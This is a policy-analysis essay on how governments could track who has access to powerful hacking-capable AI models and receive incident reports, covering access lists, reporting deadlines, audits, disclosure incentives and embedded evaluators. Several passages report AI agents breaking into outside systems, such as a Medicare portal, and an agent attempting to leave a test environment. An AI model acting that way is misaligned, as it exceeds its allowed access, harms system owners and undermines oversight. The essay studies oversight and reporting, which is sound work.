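The White House's most recent instrument is also its weakest. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor and have an independent board committee review the audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The president called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

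As the law firms describe it, the accord obliges the companies to report to their own boards. A board committee that reads an alarming audit might voluntarily tell the government. The accord may still help officials indirectly, because the companies will have to create records that officials could later obtain through a law or investigation. On 3 December the administration and the signatories agreed that each company would have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

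The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, already has legal power to compel disclosure and has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the agency to compel documents and testimony from executives. This would produce information that no company has volunteered, but it would concern past conduct and probably arrive too late to help anyone trying to patch a system.

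### Who should choose the customers

On the day Sam Altman objected to the government "picking the customers," both companies were limiting their newest models to users the authorities had vetted or at least been told about. John Coleman, legislative counsel at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, went further and said the process gave the government too much power. "No one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded," he told Reuters. A company left off Lutnick's list had no announced way to appeal, while a competitor might be using Mythos 5 to secure its own products.

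Altman has a commercial interest in choosing his own customers, but Coleman's point doesn't depend on that. It also applies beyond the June emergency, because Executive Order 14409 makes joint selection a permanent part of the voluntary framework, again without criteria. Favouritism is a greater risk when officials can remove customers than when they can only add them. Officials might want to add some because section 2(c) of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models. Pressing developers to include a water utility would correct a real omission, but the government would first need to know who was already on the list.

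In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, argues that American defenders have a short time to fix their software before China has a model like Mythos, and that the restrictions wasted part of it. He cites estimates that Chinese models are three to eight months behind. By those estimates, the 14 days before American organisations began to regain access to Mythos 5 used up between 6 and 15 per cent of the lead. The real loss was smaller, because some early users kept the older Mythos Preview and defenders were already finding flaws much faster than anyone could patch them. Ferren's argument that the government should decide on restrictions "transparently and consistently, not through reactive directives" is stronger. He also reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the ban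 to other G7 leaders as a reason not to depend on American models.

The administration argues that it had little choice because several companies had warned it within a day that the safeguards on a widely available hacking-capable model could fail, its own systems were not ready, and Anthropic had declined to pause. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Another said that innovation was the priority "but our hands were tied". It is reasonable for a government to want a short delay to patch important systems, but no American law gave officials a clear way to order one.

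That is mostly an argument for passing such a law. Anthropic, the company the directive hurt most, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the June approvals a practical interim step that did not settle how companies could release their next models widely. The framework completed in August may settle that question, but only the companies that have seen it can tell whether it does.

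## Designing an information-sharing arrangement and testing it

To avoid another dispute like the one over Anthropic's delay in providing names, officials would need an arrangement that keeps the access list current and gets incident reports to people who can act on them. Its designers could borrow from three American systems through which laboratories, pilots and banks have given the government sensitive information for decades.

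### Three working precedents

Any American laboratory that holds anthrax, Ebola virus or another pathogen on a federal list must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. It must name everyone who will have access, and the FBI must check each person against criminal and other databases before they start. The laboratory must amend its registration before it adds a person or a pathogen, and must report a theft, loss or release immediately. About 230 organisations are registered, which gives the government a current list of several thousand named people with access, far more than it has had for Mythos.

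However, the list covers only what laboratories know they have. For more than a decade, the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah shipped anthrax that its staff wrongly thought they had killed. A private laboratory found live spores in 2015, and investigators traced the material to nearly 200 laboratories, which hadn't needed to register to receive dead anthrax. Security products that run Mythos in the background could leave a similar gap, because their customers benefit from the model without appearing on any list. Access to a model can also spread faster than pathogens, which laboratories keep in known freezers. A developer can add 150 organisations in one announcement, and a user can share a password in seconds.

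Pilots and air traffic controllers can report their mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, rather than the regulator, has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before adding a report to its database, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has led to many safety warnings, but reporting is voluntary, so nobody can tell from the reports how common a mistake is.

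Anonymity would work less well for AI developers. So few companies have models like Mythos that readers could often guess who had sent a report. A warning about the Medicare portal would also have been useless without the portal's name. A confidential channel would suit reports from individual employees and reports of near misses, such as an agent that tried and failed to leave a test environment.

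Banks must tell the Treasury's financial crimes bureau about transactions they suspect involve crime, usually within 30 days of detecting them. Customers can't sue a bank for reporting them, and the bank may not tell them about the report. These reports have helped many investigations, but banks that fear fines file too many. Banks and other financial firms sent the bureau about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by a banking trade group, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4 per cent of the group's members' reports.

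TD Bank had the opposite problem. Its American business did not monitor 92 per cent of its transaction volume for more than six years, so it missed much that it should have reported. In 2024 the bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. The comparison with AI is weakest on motive, because a bank mostly reports on its customers, while a developer whose agent breaks into a government website has to report on itself.

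### What goes on the list, and when it changes

The access list needs enough detail for an official to spot a missing utility or an unexpected owner without going back to the developer.

| Field | What officials can do with it |
|---|---|
| Legal name, country and registration number | Match the customer with records that other agencies hold |
| Ultimate parent and large shareholders | Raise a concern about ownership before access starts |
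| Model, version and tier | Judge what the customer could do with it |
| Route: direct, through a cloud company, or inside another product | Know which company holds the logs |
| Contractors with logins | Include them in any screening |
| Number of users and date of last use | Tell a hospital that is looking for flaws from one that has never logged in |
| Sector | Find essential operators that are missing |
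| Security contact who answers at any hour | Send an urgent warning |

The access route matters because Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through its own service and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so four companies could hold records of its use.

If developers gave governments the names of individual users, security agencies could screen them, as the FBI screens people with access to dangerous pathogens. But this would also create a list of thousands of security specialists, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. A reasonable compromise is to name only the users in the tier with the strongest abilities, which Anthropic caps at 25 per organisation. For other tiers, the developer would keep the names and provide them within 24 hours if officials gave a reason.

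Officials could require approval of each customer, or only advance notice of each one. Approval lets them stop a risky customer, but it also lets them favour some customers over others, and it would slow defenders down as the programmes grow. Advance notice gives them the same information without a veto. The better default is notice, with a right to object in the strongest tier on grounds the government has published.

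| Event | Deadline for the developer's first report |
|---|---|
| New customer, or an existing one moving to a stronger model | Three working days before access starts |
| New owner, or new contractor with a login | Five working days after the developer learns of it |
| Access suspended or withdrawn | 24 hours |
| Suspected unauthorised use | 24 hours after reasonable suspicion |
| Suspected entry by the developer's own agent into someone else's system | 72 hours after reasonable suspicion, or 24 if the agent may still have access; the system's owner gets the same report |
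| Credible report that a model's safeguards can fail | 72 hours after receiving it |
| Test result above an agreed level, including for an unreleased model | Seven days |

Short deadlines bring more false alarms, but they are worth it when someone's system is exposed, because the developer can correct its first report later. A capability result can wait a week because officials need it for planning rather than for urgent steps such as taking a website offline. The table includes a row on safeguards because officials learned of Amazon's finding about Fable 5 through a chance remark.

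### Who receives the information, and what they send back

Anthropic may have given SK Telecom's name to one part of the government while another part was waiting for it. If all reports went to one body that issued time-stamped receipts, both sides could later establish who had known what. Sending every report to several agencies would protect against one being slow, but no agency would be clearly responsible for acting.

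The NSA has secure systems and staff who understand the threat, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so foreign customers would hesitate to appear in its files. CAISI knows the models but is small and has been losing people. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together public and private organisations might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. Foreign governments might trust such a body more, though it couldn't impose fines. CISA already warns utilities and hospitals, so it is probably the best choice in the United States, provided Congress pays to rebuild the agency's staff. CISA would forward test results to CAISI and the NSA, while vulnerability reports would continue to go to Gold Eagle.

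The receiving body also needs rules for passing information on. Requiring the developer's consent might make companies more candid, but it could let them delay a warning to a victim. Incident warnings should therefore go to the affected country's cyber agency within 24 hours, with or without consent. Customers' names should go only to agencies that screen customers or defend infrastructure, and those agencies should not use them to regulate the customers or to choose suppliers.

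Developers should get something in return for their notices. The receiving body should answer each one within three working days and, if it objects, name the owner, affiliate or contractor that concerns it. If it doesn't answer in time, access can start. It should also tell developers which essential operators are missing from their lists and which groups are trying to gain access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that people outside the administration were confused about its programme for trusted partners. Published criteria would help. Banks have long complained that they rarely hear whether anyone used their reports, which makes it hard to learn what is worth sending.

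### Checking the list and protecting it

Every week the developer should compare the list with all the accounts that can open the model, including accounts nobody has used. An account with no matching customer belongs either to a customer the developer failed to report or to an intruder. The comparison is easy to automate, but a developer that wanted to hide a customer could tamper with it, so someone else has to repeat it from time to time.

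Government staff could do this themselves, but they would see which flaws each customer was looking for. An outside auditor is better for most purposes, as long as the developer doesn't pick or pay it. The auditor needs account records and times of use, but seldom needs to see what users typed.

A small sample would be enough to find a large gap. Suppose 161 organisations have accounts and 50 are missing from the list, as may have happened in the spring. An auditor who picked ten accounts at random would miss all 50 with a probability of

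(111 ÷ 161) × (110 ÷ 160) × … × (102 ÷ 152) ≈ 0.02,

and so would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one organisation were missing, the same sample would find it about 6 per cent of the time. Since officials were most upset about a single customer, the auditor should compare the full list.

This comparison misses intruders who use a customer's login, so the developer also has to check its logs for odd patterns, such as a familiar account on an unfamiliar device. These checks have to start at launch, because the unauthorised users reported in April got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026, *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*).

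The list also needs protection. If the government keeps a copy, officials can search it without alerting the developer, which matters when they suspect a customer of spying. Leaving the data with the developer gives thieves one fewer place to steal it from, but the developer then learns whom officials are investigating. It would make sense for the government to hold organisations' names and the developer to keep most users' names. The receiving body should record every search and delete former customers' records after a fixed period. Insiders, as well as hackers, could expose the data. A Treasury official gave suspicious-activity reports to a journalist, and in 2020 news organisations published stories based on more than 2,100 of them.

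### When a company gains by disclosing

Suppose that disclosing something costs a company c, that officials discover concealment with probability p, and that the penalty is then F. A company that weighs only money discloses when

c < pF.

If disclosure costs a company $2 million and the penalty for concealment is $5 million, a 0.2 chance of discovery makes the expected penalty $1 million, and the company conceals. At a 0.5 chance, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, and the company discloses. It switches when the chance of discovery reaches 0.4, which is the cost of disclosure divided by the penalty (c ÷ F).

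Audits raise p. Say that victims, journalists and employees would between them expose a fifth of concealed cases, and that an audit independently catches a share a of all cases. Then

p = 1 − 0.8 × (1 − a).

An audit that caught a quarter of cases would bring p to 0.4, and one that caught three-eighths would bring it to 0.5. So if the penalty is two and a half times the cost of disclosure, a fairly mediocre audit is enough. Without an audit, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million.

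Legal protection lowers c. Some of the $2 million may be the expected cost of lawsuits that use the company's own report as evidence. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such lawsuits give companies reason to put less in writing. If a law kept prompt reports out of private lawsuits and so saved the company $1.2 million, c would fall to $0.8 million and the company would disclose even when p was 0.2. The protection should cover only the report, because otherwise a company could escape liability for a break-in by reporting it.

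One important thing the formula leaves out is that the company may not know what has happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach. A rule that punishes only concealment can even give companies a reason not to monitor their agents, because a company that doesn't watch them has nothing to report. Developers therefore need a separate duty to monitor, like the one TD Bank broke, with its own penalty.

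Disclosure may also cost a company far more than $2 million. Anthropic lost two products for 18 days after Amazon spoke to officials, and a modest fine would not outweigh the fear of a similar loss. The government can reduce this fear only by responding proportionately to reports and publishing in advance what it will do with them.

Protecting employees who might expose a concealed incident is another way to raise p, since their interests can differ from the company's. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is correct, employees who fear dismissal are less likely to expose a concealed incident.

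Penalties should rise with the seriousness of the failure. A company that finds and corrects its own mistake within ten days should pay nothing, or its staff will be tempted to leave mistakes alone. For late reports, a fixed sum plus a daily fine would work better than a daily fine alone, which is too small at first. In the example with p at 0.5, the penalty has to exceed $4 million, and a fine of $250,000 a day would take 16 days to reach that amount. Knowingly false reports deserve much larger fines and, if repeated, a ban on adding customers. Officials should reserve export controls for cases where the model itself is the danger.

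### Differential access and compulsory reporting

Some current proposals would do part of this. In 2025 researchers proposed "differential access", in which developers decide who may use a model's hacking abilities in a way that favours defenders. Developers would promote weak models widely, manage access to stronger ones, and by default give the strongest only to a few vetted defenders. They would rate each defender by how much other people depend on it and how securely it could use the model. A rural hospital that many people rely on but that has few security staff might get help through a security firm instead of having its own account.

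These ratings would give officials and developers a common basis for choosing customers, which Executive Order 14409 does not provide, and the ratings could easily be added to the access list. But the proposal is mainly advice to developers and doesn't entitle a government to know whom they chose. In its most restrictive version, a government or developer keeps the model to itself and uses it to attack other organisations' systems, with their permission, so that those organisations can fix the weaknesses it finds. The access list would then be very short, but officials would also want a list of the organisations tested.

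Governments would learn more if companies had to report capabilities and incidents. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives a reason to ask for capability reports early. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train can run on a few, and once it exists, it is hard to prove that every copy has been deleted. An official who first hears of a dangerous model when it is stolen has few good options. Barnett is mainly concerned with whether governments could still halt AI development if they decided to, and he would rely on monitoring chips to make that possible. He accepts that governments may not need such close monitoring if they are content with less assurance, including those that rely on companies' reports.

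Reporting is much cheaper than monitoring every large cluster of chips, but it depends on the developer running good tests and describing them honestly, so it would work best alongside government testing and audits. Developers have not opposed legislation outright. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a five-part vision for an AI law.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

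On 12 September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. By late November Anthropic had done more than OpenAI to keep that promise.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work. The choice was awkward because Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

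METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is more independent. By mid-October six of its staff had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators get less, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

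METR's first results show the value and limits of such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. People who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that an informed outsider disagreed.

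They still can't check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That reason is plausible for withholding the evidence from the public but weaker for withholding it from a government that can protect secrets.

OpenAI moved more cautiously. In September it published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will stay for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour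 such as deception.

These terms give the assessors less access than an employee would have. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance and that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to others. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and thought the assessors well chosen but concluded, rightly it seems, that the programme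 did not meet Altman's commitment.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners work for and report to the regulator, and they have legal powers. METR has access because Anthropic invited it, and it publishes its findings. It also can't see customer data, so it couldn't check an access list.

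Evaluators could do more about incidents. One of METR's two assessments at OpenAI covers monitoring, and could show whether the company would notice another break-in like the one at Medicare. But evaluators can have too much material to review themselves. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one of them described as often wrong or overconfident. It is also very hard to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the settings tested, according to Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

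### The late list and the Medicare breach

SK Telecom had access to Mythos by 4 June. Under the arrangement, Anthropic would have had to give notice three working days before granting access, so CISA would have received the name by 1 June at the latest, the day before the public announcement. The same rule would have covered the rest of the 50. Any that had joined before officials approved the 111 would already have been on the list, which starts with every existing customer.

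If Anthropic had forgotten to report SK Telecom, the weekly comparison should have found the account within seven days. The comparison has to include idle accounts, because none of the Korean companies had used the model in practice before the export order, and a comparison based on use would have missed SK Telecom.

Officials would still have had to decide whether the carrier was a risk. The list would have shown them that SK Telecom and SK hynix had the same parent, and they would have had three working days to object to either company and give a reason. The export order might have followed anyway, because Amazon's warning came separately. But officials told The Spokesman-Review that before lifting the controls they wanted Anthropic to account for everyone who had received Mythos, and they could have checked that in an afternoon with a complete list.

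The Medicare case depends much more on when OpenAI noticed the breach. The table compares the actual dates with those under two versions of the arrangement, one in which OpenAI still finds the breach on 12 August and one in which live monitoring finds it within 48 hours, as OpenAI's monitoring later did in New South Wales.

| Who needed to know | When they were told | Found on 12 August | Found within 48 hours |
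|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | By 15 August | By 24 June |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 15 September | By 16 August | By 25 June |

With better reporting alone, the Australian cyber agency would have found out 30 days sooner. With live monitoring as well, it would have found out 82 days sooner, though nobody knows whether the later system would have caught this agent. The second route to the Australian government is also useful, because the Australian Signals Directorate could have telephoned Services Australia while OpenAI's email was still unread.

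All of this assumes that an American law covers research models that no customer has used, and that CISA promptly passes bad news about an American company to a foreign government. An ally that doubts that CISA would do this could require developers selling in its market to notify its own agency directly.

### How an auditor could judge it

An auditor should measure how things stand before the arrangement starts, or nobody will be able to tell whether it helped.

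| Measure | What would count as a warning |
|---|---|
| Share of accounts that match a customer on the list | Anything below 100 per cent that the developer can't explain |
| Time from event to the developer's discovery | No fall from the weeks or months common in 2026 |
| Share of incidents that the developer finds before a victim, journalist or researcher does | No rise from the 2026 level |
| Time from discovery to first report, and from report to the affected organisation | Frequent reports just before the deadline, or any after it |
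| Share of notices that the government answers on time and with reasons | Many objections without a stated ground |
| Share of reports that lead to any action | A fall towards the 4 per cent in the banking survey |
| Searches of the list by officials without a recorded purpose | Any |

For the third measure, seven incidents described above give a rough starting point. The developer was the first to report three: the Medicare breach, the later New South Wales breach, and Anthropic's three break-ins. Victims, researchers or journalists were first to report the other four. The sample leaves out undiscovered incidents, so the developers' true record could be much worse.

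The auditor can also test the checks by planting accounts that aren't on the list, without telling the staff who run the comparison. If the staff found 12 of 20 planted accounts, the 95 per cent range for the underlying detection rate would be about 39 to 78 per cent, all of it above the 25 per cent that an audit needed in the earlier example. The test is weaker evidence about deliberate concealment, because a company hiding a customer would take more trouble than an auditor planting an account.

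An arrangement that scored well on every measure would still miss some risks. An approved customer could misuse the model while keeping to its normal pattern of work, or lend a login to someone who did the same. Thieves who copied a model's weights could run it without an account, and so could anyone who downloaded an open-weight model. Developers in countries outside the arrangement would report nothing.

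Officials could also receive everything they asked for and still not act on it. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that federal technology leaders lacked White House guidance on Mythos. A better report from Anthropic would not have given them that guidance.
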